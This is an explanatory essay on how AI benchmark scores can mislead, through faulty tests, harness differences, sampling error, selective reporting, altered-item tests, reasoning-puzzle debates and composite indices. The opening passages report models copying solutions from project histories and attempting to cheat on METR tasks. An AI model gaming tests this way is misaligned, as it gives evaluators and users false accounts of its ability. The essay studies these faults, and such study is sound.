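Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI's retraction. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that it did so because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The copied code passes the tests because it is the correct code.

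The result can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts attempts at cheating. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when attempts at cheating counted as failures, which is METR's usual practice, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

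A system can even pass some tasks by doing nothing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. In that study, an agent that took no action passed 38% of a set of airline tasks. This can happen when the right outcome is to leave the booking unchanged, for instance because the airline's rules forbid a refund. The final database is then correct, so the agent passes whether or not it understood the rules. Evaluators can easily find this fault by running a do-nothing agent.

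Many agent tests use a language model as the grader, which raises the question of whether it marks as a person would. Simple agreement between two graders can mislead. Suppose that each of them passes 90% of attempts. Even if they decided at random they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 85% is poor. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

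(0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17,

on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Of 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban examined, 26 reported no statistic of this kind.

Caban, who works at the software company Red Hat, picked the papers by hand and included some because they illustrated the problem, so the count doesn't show how common the omission is across the field. He also proposes estimating a test's overall validity by multiplying the validity of its tasks, any simulated users and its grading. If these were 70%, 80% and 75%, the overall validity would be 42%. He calls this a heuristic. He applied it to four benchmarks, but three of them use a single fixed rule for scoring and have no second grader to compare, so he couldn't quantify the validity of their grading.

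### Differences of harness

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in one run and 70.3% in another on the same benchmark. The only stated difference between the runs was the harness.

The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score for each level is the number of actions a typical successful person took divided by the number the model took, squared. A model that needs twice as many actions therefore gets 25%. A model that finished every level but always used 19% more actions than the typical successful person would score about 70%, so a score of 70.3% doesn't mean that the model failed three games in ten.

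ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, gives every model the same simple interface in its standard harness. The model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted harness uses features from the model's developer. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it summarises the history when that gets long. The reported results differ a good deal:

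| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The case for adapted harnesses is that a standard one can hide a model's ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how this happened to GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest part of the history once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Anyone who had cited the low score as proof that the model couldn't learn a new game would have been at least partly wrong.

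But an adapted harness can also contain people's solutions to the problem. In early trials of ARC-AGI-3, researchers built harnesses around a few of the public games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that are available to every customer. He acknowledges that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

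The 100% score is the relevant figure for the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can play these games as efficiently as a typical person, as long as the claim includes the adapter. The standard score is safer for ranking models. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard harness, which puts it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparing that 81.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% would reverse the order and credit GPT-6.2 Astra with what its harness did.

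Using the same harness for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a simple interface may suit one developer's model better than another's. ARC Prize promised in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* to publish both scores from then on, clearly labelled. It also declined to treat either score as proof of general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

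### Sampling error

Even with sound tasks and grading, a score depends partly on which tasks the benchmark's makers happened to choose. For a score p on n independent tasks, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is 3.5 points here. A score of 80% on 500 tasks is therefore compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 76.5% to 83.5% on tasks of that kind.

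Suppose that model A solves 400 of the tasks (80%) and model B solves 415 (83%). If each had taken its own random set of 500, the 3-point difference would have an interval of 4.8 points either way, and B's lead could easily be luck. In practice both models take the same tasks, so neither can be lucky in getting an easier set. What matters then is the tasks on which they disagree. Say that both solve 385, only A solves 15, only B solves 30, and neither solves the other 70. The standard error of the difference is

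√(15 + 30 − (30 − 15)²/500) / 500 ≈ 0.013,

so the interval shrinks to 2.6 points either way. B's lead is between 0.4 and 5.6 points, and probably real.

A and B could get the same two scores while disagreeing on many more tasks. If A solved 55 tasks that B missed, and B solved 70 that A missed, the interval would be 4.4 points either way and the comparison would be inconclusive. Readers can't distinguish these cases using the two scores alone, which is a good reason for evaluators to publish results task by task.

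Related tasks, by contrast, widen the interval. The 500 tasks come from only 12 projects, and a model that does well on some of a project's tasks will tend to do well on the rest, because it knows the project. If each project supplied m tasks, and results within a project had a correlation of ρ, the interval would grow by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With about 42 tasks per project and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the 3.5 points become about 6. But nearly half the tasks come from Django, which widens the interval further. This correction applies to claims about other Python projects. Someone predicting only results on further issues from the same 12 projects, in the same proportions, can mostly ignore it.

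None of these intervals allows for contamination or bad tests. A larger benchmark with the same faults would give a more precise wrong answer.

### Selective reporting

Choosing which result to publish can raise a score without anyone falsifying anything. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 80%, on 500 tasks. If their chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 83.3% on average. A company that publishes only that score gains about 3 points from luck, and the usual error bar doesn't account for this selection.

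Repeated entries to a public leaderboard can also make scores misleading, even when the questions stay secret. *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks* (Lin, Campos and colleagues, 2022) examined the leaderboards for MS MARCO, which rank systems for searching documents and passages, and pointed out that every submission leaks some information about the hidden test set. With yes-or-no questions, a contestant could exploit this without reading the questions, by submitting random answers many times, keeping the sets that happened to score above 50%, and combining them by majority vote. The combined answers would do well on the leaderboard but no better than chance on new questions.

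Organisers can defend against this by keeping another hidden set for the final ranking. The ARC Prize Foundation followed a similar principle in earlier contests, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that it reports top scores only on its private and semi-private tasks. Scores on public tasks can benefit from selective reruns. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model to rerun every public game on which their system scored below 80, and kept the higher score. They disclosed this rule, but a player in a new game couldn't apply it because the player doesn't see the score.

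Companies also choose what to compare a score with. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%. News reports compared this with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the older model's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the comparison, which TNW's own earlier coverage had also made. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

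TNW also reported *Fortune*'s finding that OpenAI had changed five figures in the announcement after publishing it. Astra's rate of false statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford used the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI offered a more innocent explanation, that models, settings and grading are still changing in the last hours before a launch. Some of the edits also raised a competitor's scores. The edits alone don't show which explanation is right. Chen suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a figure.

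Publishing more of the results leaves less room to select favorable ones. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed how performance varied with the amount of reasoning, rather than giving a single score. ARC Prize did the same for GPT-6 Astra. Across six settings, the adapted score, which OpenAI advertised, ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%, while the standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Picking the best setting therefore made much less difference to the advertised score than to the standard one.

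### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Readers can't run most of these checks themselves. Jatin Ganhotra, who writes about coding agents, proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail" in an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. Each published score would come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, any unstated requirements in its tests, the steps taken against leakage, and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the record would include a separate score for that part.

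That separate score could be very different. A model that solves 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified scores 80%. If none of those 400 are among the 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty, the model scores 96% on the remaining 418. This would overstate its ability somewhat, because the audit covered only tasks that another model had often failed, and removing them makes the test easier. A clean subset should come from a review of every task, whether or not models had solved it. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate even the inflated score because, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI published its findings without saying which tasks were faulty.

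Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding test, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but disclosed nothing about what the test contained. If the test had 100 tasks, each score would have a margin of error of almost 9 points either way and the improvement could be due to chance, whereas with 5,000 tasks chance would be very unlikely to explain it.

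Laboratories already disclose a little. Ganhotra found footnotes about possible memorisation beside the scores in the announcements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. But if a full audit trail included a public list of hidden requirements, the next model's training data would contain details it is supposed to lack. Benchmark makers could avoid this by showing the list only to outside auditors and publishing the auditors' counts along with the score on the clean tasks.

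## Changing the test to see whether the ability holds

A model could earn its 80% on SWE-bench Verified without contamination or faulty tests and still depend on details that have nothing to do with fixing bugs, such as the names of functions. Evaluators check for this with altered-item tests, which change the items in ways that should not matter to anyone who has the ability. The procedure has four steps:

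1. Say in advance what the ability should be indifferent to. A programmer who can fix a function can still fix it after someone renames it.
2. Change only that, and check that the correct answer is still correct.
3. Run the model on both versions, and run the original version twice, because scores vary from run to run.
4. Give both versions to people.

Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 original tasks on the first run, 398 on the second, and 350 after the renaming, while programmers solve 90% of both versions. The model's score barely changed between the first two runs, and the renamed tasks are no harder for people, so the new names probably caused the model's drop from 80% to 70%.

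Retesting only the tasks that the model got right is a mistake. If a model with an 80% chance on every task got 400 right, it would solve only about 320 of them on a second attempt, even if nobody had changed them. Erik Arakelyan of the University of Copenhagen and his colleagues selected items this way in a test that Ananya described. Six models had judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and the researchers then reworded the second sentence without changing its meaning. On sentences from outside the training data, the models changed as many as 58% of their decisions, which is probably too many for selection alone to explain.

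### Surface, difficulty and rule

Changing the names, wording or order of answers in a test question leaves the underlying problem the same. If a model's score falls after such a change, the original score depended partly on something irrelevant, possibly on memory of the original question. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025), a sceptical survey of such tests, cites a study in which reordering multiple-choice answers changed accuracy by up to 25 percentage points.

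Extra steps make an item harder, and almost everyone does worse on harder items. A drop in score is therefore weak evidence by itself, although the kind of mistake can be informative.

Other tests change the rule, for example by asking for arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10. A drop in performance suggests that the skill is partly specific to the familiar rule. People also find unfamiliar rules harder, so comparing models with people matters most for these tests.

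### New numbers and irrelevant kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, varied the surface details and difficulty of questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. This produced 50 tests of 100 questions each, which they gave to 25 models.

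They also wrote versions with one or two extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant remark. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
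|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama3-8B (instruct) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Most of the smaller models lost several points when both names and numbers changed. Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers. Contamination could explain this, but so could harder arithmetic, because the new numbers produced slightly more three-digit answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that the two models they checked added numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly, so the arithmetic is probably not the main cause.

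The drops may also be partly due to chance. Phi-3-mini scored 85% on only 100 original questions, so its score has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, which is larger than its 4.3-point drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues at first treated the original score as exact and found significant drops for nearly all the models. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues objected that the original questions are a sample too. In their revised paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant if the original questions are treated as a sample.

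The paper also treats the variation between the 50 tests as a sign of fragile reasoning. Phi-3-mini's scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. A solver with a fixed 80.7% chance of answering each question correctly would have a standard deviation of 3.9 points on tests of this length, so random slips are enough to explain the variation. But the model was not perfectly consistent, since a solver unaffected by changes to names and numbers would have got the same questions right every time.

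The drops caused by irrelevant remarks are far too big to be due to chance, and for most models they persisted when the prompt included eight worked examples of the same question without the remark. They are harder to interpret, because school problems rarely contain useless information and a reader may assume that every number is there for a reason. One problem is to work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to donate some of each. The official answer ignores the donation, so two models that left out the donated items were marked wrong, though some people might well do the same. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that a schoolchild with a real understanding of mathematics would not vary as the models did, but they tested no children.

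GSM-Symbolic suggested that language models at the time were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated steps from their training data. The kiwi results support a narrower claim, that models in 2024 often used numbers they should have ignored. On the harder questions, o1-preview scored 94% with two extra conditions, which counts against the broad claim. That model dates from September 2024 and was among the newest in the study, so the results don't show how often current models use irrelevant numbers.

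### Changing the rule

In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 familiar tasks with one rule changed, which researchers call counterfactual tasks. GPT-4 had to solve logic problems that started from false premises and add numbers in base 9, such as 27 + 62. The digits 7 and 2 make nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. The next column also makes nine, so the answer is 100 instead of the usual 89. According to Ananya, GPT-4 did better than chance in base 9 but far better in base 10. These results suggest that GPT-4 either had a general method that it applied unreliably or relied on different methods for different problems, but the drop alone doesn't show which.

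Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell added a human comparison in 2024. They used letter-string analogies, such as "if abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?", and shuffled the alphabet so that a different letter came next. People still did well, but the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply. The psychologist Taylor Webb and two colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet also requires counting positions in a list, which language models did badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it could solve the altered problems.

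That reply weakens the claim that GPT-4 could not form the analogy, although GPT-4 without code still did worse than people. It also illustrates how changing a rule can add a skill that the original test didn't require. Evaluators can test that skill separately, for instance by asking only which letter comes two places after a given letter in the shuffled alphabet.

More recent models have been tested on stranger rules. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which come without instructions, make it hard to argue that models succeed only with rules from their training.

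### Right answers from the wrong rule

Researchers can also alter a test item to remove the information a solver is supposed to need. The Winograd Schema Challenge tests common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. For example, a tree falls through a roof, and the owner needs to get "it" repaired. In a 2021 study that Ananya described, Yanai Elazar and colleagues changed such sentences until they no longer made sense. Common sense can't help with those, so a model should score about 50% by guessing. RoBERTa, an older language model, still got at least 60%. It must have gotten some answers right through word associations. For instance, people write about repairing roofs more often than about repairing trees.

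Evaluators can also ask a model to show its steps. Nouha Dziri and colleagues checked each step of the multiplications that GPT models wrote out, and sometimes found that a correct final answer followed incorrect intermediate steps.

In 2025, Mitchell's research group applied this idea to ConceptARC, a collection of puzzles in the style of ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The group asked models to state the rule in words as well as produce the finished grid. When the puzzles were given as text, some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules captured the intended idea much less often than people's did and relied more on surface features. When the puzzles were given as images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, even though many of their stated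 rules were right. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' grasp of the ideas with text and understated it with images.

The rule a model writes to explain its answer may not match the computation that produced it. A better check is to build a new puzzle on which the intended rule and the suspected shortcut give different answers.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple made puzzles longer while keeping their rules the same. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested "reasoning models", which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, on four puzzles:

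- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space, in at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
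- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

Each model had 25 attempts at every size and had to list all its moves. A program checked the list, and one illegal move meant failure.

Every model's accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles got harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Claude also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and went wrong as early as the fourth move. Near the point where accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Accuracy hardly improved even when the researchers supplied the solution method for Hanoi and Checker Jumping.

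Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked generalisable reasoning beyond a certain complexity, and that current approaches might be hitting fundamental barriers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, went further. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he wrote that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching artificial general intelligence seemed "truly remote".

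### The replies

Lawsen (2025) raised two main problems in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he credited mostly to the AI model Claude Opus. The first was that the researchers had included River Crossing puzzles that have no solution and counted every attempt at them as a failure. River Crossing can't be solved with six or more pairs when the boat holds three people.

Lawsen's second objection was that the longer solutions did not fit in the models' answers. A Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce, and the models could write at most 64,000, enough for a complete solution with up to 12 disks. Some answers also stopped early, with a note that the rest was omitted to keep the answer short. When he asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, the models nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

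Including unsolvable puzzles was a clear error. The output limit explains much less, because most models collapsed before nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledged in a corrected version. He then suggested that the models stopped early because they misjudged their own limits. His programming test doesn't show whether a model can carry out the moves, because programs for Hanoi are common in textbooks and a model can write one from memory.

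In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They kept their conclusion, pointing out that with eight disks the first mistake typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, well within the limit. They did not allow tools because they wanted to test whether the models could carry out the steps themselves.

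Other critics questioned whether the models' failures showed a lack of reasoning. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* argues that the researchers passed over mundane explanations in favour of the grander hypothesis. The economist Kevin Bryan, quoted in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, suggested one such explanation, that developers train models to give an approximate answer when a full solution would take too long. This could account for the shorter reasoning on bigger puzzles.

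Another mundane explanation is that small errors add up. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p and never repairs a mistake, it completes t moves with probability pᵗ. With p = 0.99, that is 73% for five disks, 8% for eight and 0.003% for ten. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find the number of steps a model can complete half the time:

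H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

The formula gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues also tested execution on its own by giving models a list of words, each with a number beside it, and asking them to add up the numbers for a long series of those words. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. The formula is only a rough guide, because models without written reasoning became more likely to err when their earlier errors were in their input.

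### What the reruns found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each setting. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat that held four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where few sequences of moves work. On Hanoi, it still began to fail at around eight disks, even when it had to give only a few moves at a time, so output limits can't fully explain the Hanoi result.

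Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave three models an explicit method for Hanoi and saw the same collapse as the number of moves grew. They attribute it to small errors in how a model picks out the relevant parts of a long text. In their account, these errors build up until they cross a threshold and the model produces a wrong token. In one simple case of their formula, the accuracy on a task of length c is

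1 − exp(−1 / (r c²)),

where r measures the noise in the model. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A curve like this looks like a sudden loss of ability, although the method and the amount of noise have not changed.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, and it fitted most of them well. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but it worked once they told the model which method to use. They infer that the model had been switching between methods. A good fit makes accumulated noise a plausible cause of the Hanoi collapse, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

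If the errors are mostly random, checking each move should remove them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move they made separate calls to a model, showing it only what it needed for that move, and continued until one answer led all the others by k votes. If each call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

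1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of four gives 99%. The system completed it without a mistake, using a fairly small model that did no extended reasoning. But Meyerson and colleagues had divided the task into steps themselves. Their result shows that a model can make the individual moves reliably with enough checking, but not whether it could have organised the work on its own.

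Voting works less well on Checker Jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that errors clustered on a few positions, where a model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. A typical mistake was to lose or add one checker when copying a long row of identical ones. The difficult positions differed between models, which suggests that the difficulty does not come from the task itself.

Pushkin and Abbé gave the models the strategy and had them predict eight moves ahead wherever their single-move answers disagreed. With 13 checkers a side, o4-mini's success rate rose from 0% with simple voting to 76%. GPT-5.2 reached 80% with 17 a side, which takes 323 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues had reported that performance collapsed at around 24 moves.

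Models' performance therefore does collapse on long puzzles, even when they are given the method. But the evidence points mostly to slips in carrying out a known procedure. Neither the original experiment nor the reruns established a fixed limit on what models can work out. A company could still reasonably refuse to let a model carry out hundreds of unchecked steps, whatever causes the slips.

### Comparing the drop with people's

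Shojaee and colleagues did not test people on their puzzles. Marcus conceded that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, and replied that this is why we invented computers. That is a good reason to want reliable machines, but his concession undermines the inference that a model that fails is not reasoning, since nobody concludes this about people who fail.

Fodor argues that the comparison with people is misleading, because people make mistakes through lapses of attention or memory, while language models make them because they learn shortcuts and miss the structure of the problem. But the copying mistakes in Checker Jumping look more like lapses than a misunderstanding of the game. Fodor's case is stronger for tests of whether GPT-4 could work out what someone with a false belief would think. GPT-4 scored nearly 100% on some versions and zero on two slightly different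 ones. Its average score across all the versions would describe its ability poorly, and a claim based only on the easy versions would be wrong.

Even a score of zero on one version of a test doesn't prove that the ability is absent, because the model may succeed on another version. Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to do long multiplication by first rewriting each number as a polynomial, which labels each digit with its place. With these instructions, it multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

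## Testing whether separate scores add up to a general ability

People who claim that a model has a general ability usually cite its scores on many tests. Models that do well in mathematics tend to do well in coding, science and law too, and the scores have risen together, so it is natural to infer that one general ability explains them all. Psychologists have argued about the same inference in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general intelligence, which he called g. Their main tool is factor analysis, which researchers now use on AI models.

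### What a common factor is

Suppose six invented models take three tests:

| Model | Size | Maths | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | small | 34 | 34 | 28 |
| B | small | 26 | 26 | 32 |
| C | medium | 54 | 48 | 54 |
| D | medium | 46 | 52 | 46 |
| E | large | 68 | 74 | 74 |
| F | large | 72 | 66 | 66 |

The correlation between any two of the tests is 0.96, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Factor analysis explains such correlations by assuming that each model has an unobserved ability g, and that each test depends on it to some degree:

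score = λ × g + remainder.

The scores and g are on a standard scale, λ is the test's "loading", and the remainders of different tests are unrelated. The correlation between two tests should then equal the product of their loadings. A loading of 0.98 on every test fits this table, since 0.98 × 0.98 is about 0.96. With that loading, the common factor accounts for 96% of the variation in scores.

The next step is to compare each model only with the other one of its size. The small models average 30 on every test, so model A is 4 points above average in maths and coding and 2 below in law. Once the size averages are subtracted from all the scores, the correlation between any two tests is exactly zero. Knowing that a model is better at maths than the other one of its size doesn't help predict its law score, so the common factor in this table was just size.

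The factor may still be real. The table can't rule out that larger models do better at everything because size gives them a general ability. Similarly, if a school gives the same reading and arithmetic tests to all its pupils from six to sixteen, the scores will have a strong common factor, which is mostly age, and shoe size will correlate with it too. The older pupils do know more, but the factor is no evidence that a ten-year-old who reads well is also good at arithmetic.

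Scores on different tests may also correlate for reasons other than model size. Developers train their models on much the same internet text and try to improve on the same well-known benchmarks. Tests can also share a format, so a model that handles multiple-choice questions badly loses marks on every test that uses them. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a common factor in tests of creativity, then checked whether a shared format explained it by grouping the tests by type of scoring and repeating the analysis within each group. The factor persisted.

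*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied a closely related method to 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. One component explained 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people. The sample ran from Llama 2 to DeepSeek R1, and later models were better at nearly everything, so the higher figure doesn't mean that AI models have a more general intelligence than people. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark, the component still explained 77%. Release date therefore accounts for some of the component but not most of it, although 19 models is a small sample.

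Krakauer also distinguishes the statistical factor from a single capacity that might cause it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests could correlate because each draws on many small abilities, some of which other tests also use. A common factor would then appear even if no general ability caused it.

The same result can support opposite arguments. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. The paper presents this both as strong evidence of a general capability and as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing and that the field needs different ones.

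### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known composite score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), starts from the assumption that one number is enough. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they developed because benchmarks go out of date so quickly that old and new models have rarely taken the same ones. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assume that

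score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is higher when the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then raises the score a lot. Ho and colleagues adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to 1,324 real scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

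In their results, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and GPT-4o has 1.77. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts scores of 79% for GPT-5 and 39% for GPT-4o. If the difficulty is 3 instead, it predicts 33% and 8%. A new model that was tested only on the harder benchmark and scored 33% would therefore be rated equal to GPT-5. The method can compare models that have no test in common this way, provided that enough other models have been tested on both benchmarks.

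The published ECI uses newer data and larger numbers. The November 11, 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 and GPT-6 Astra 169. This puts Claude Fable 5.2 ahead on the benchmarks in the index, but it doesn't make the model 3% more capable, because the zero point is arbitrary. The original version set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense.

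Ho and colleagues acknowledge the limits of these numbers. They write that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means. The scores depend on which benchmarks are included, and the collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Many of the results come from outside sources that used different harnesses. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even though the models hadn't changed.

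They also say that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. They cite a separate analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, in which two components explained most of the variation in scores. The first was roughly the general score. He named the second "Claudiness", meaning good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

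The ECI's formula assumes that a general ability exists, so the ECI can't be evidence for one. It would assign every model a single capability even if the tests had nothing in common, and only the size of the errors would show that they didn't. The errors are moderate. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average, so one number summarises these benchmarks fairly well.

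### Taking model size into account

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to separate models' ability from their size. He took the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The scores covered 19 sets of questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, on tasks ranging from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the sets had in common. The models' size, measured by their number of parameters, accounted for 47% of their differences on this factor.

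Kearns then combined factor analysis with scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's performance from its size. In his version, size influences several separate capabilities, and these produce the scores, with some error. He also stretched the scores using

log((s − c) / (1 − s)),

where s is the score and c is what a model would get by guessing. If guessing earns 50%, a rise from 90% to 95% counts for twice as much as a rise from 70% to 75%.

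In the combined version, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. The first was strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks such as recognising sarcasm, and the third on problems with many steps. Kearns concluded that the single general factor had been illusory and was a proxy for model size.

His results don't fully support this conclusion. When he stretched the scores without adjusting for size, he got almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the stretching, not the adjustment for size, seems to have split the dominant factor. All three factors still rose with size. In a simpler check, he subtracted the effect of size from every score, and the average correlation between the sets fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so something other than size was still making the scores correlate.

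Kearns also tested whether the capabilities he identified could predict scores on sets of questions he had held back. The predictions were more accurate than those of an existing method on 12 of the 19 sets, and the average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the existing method. But the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64), so the improvement may have been due to luck.

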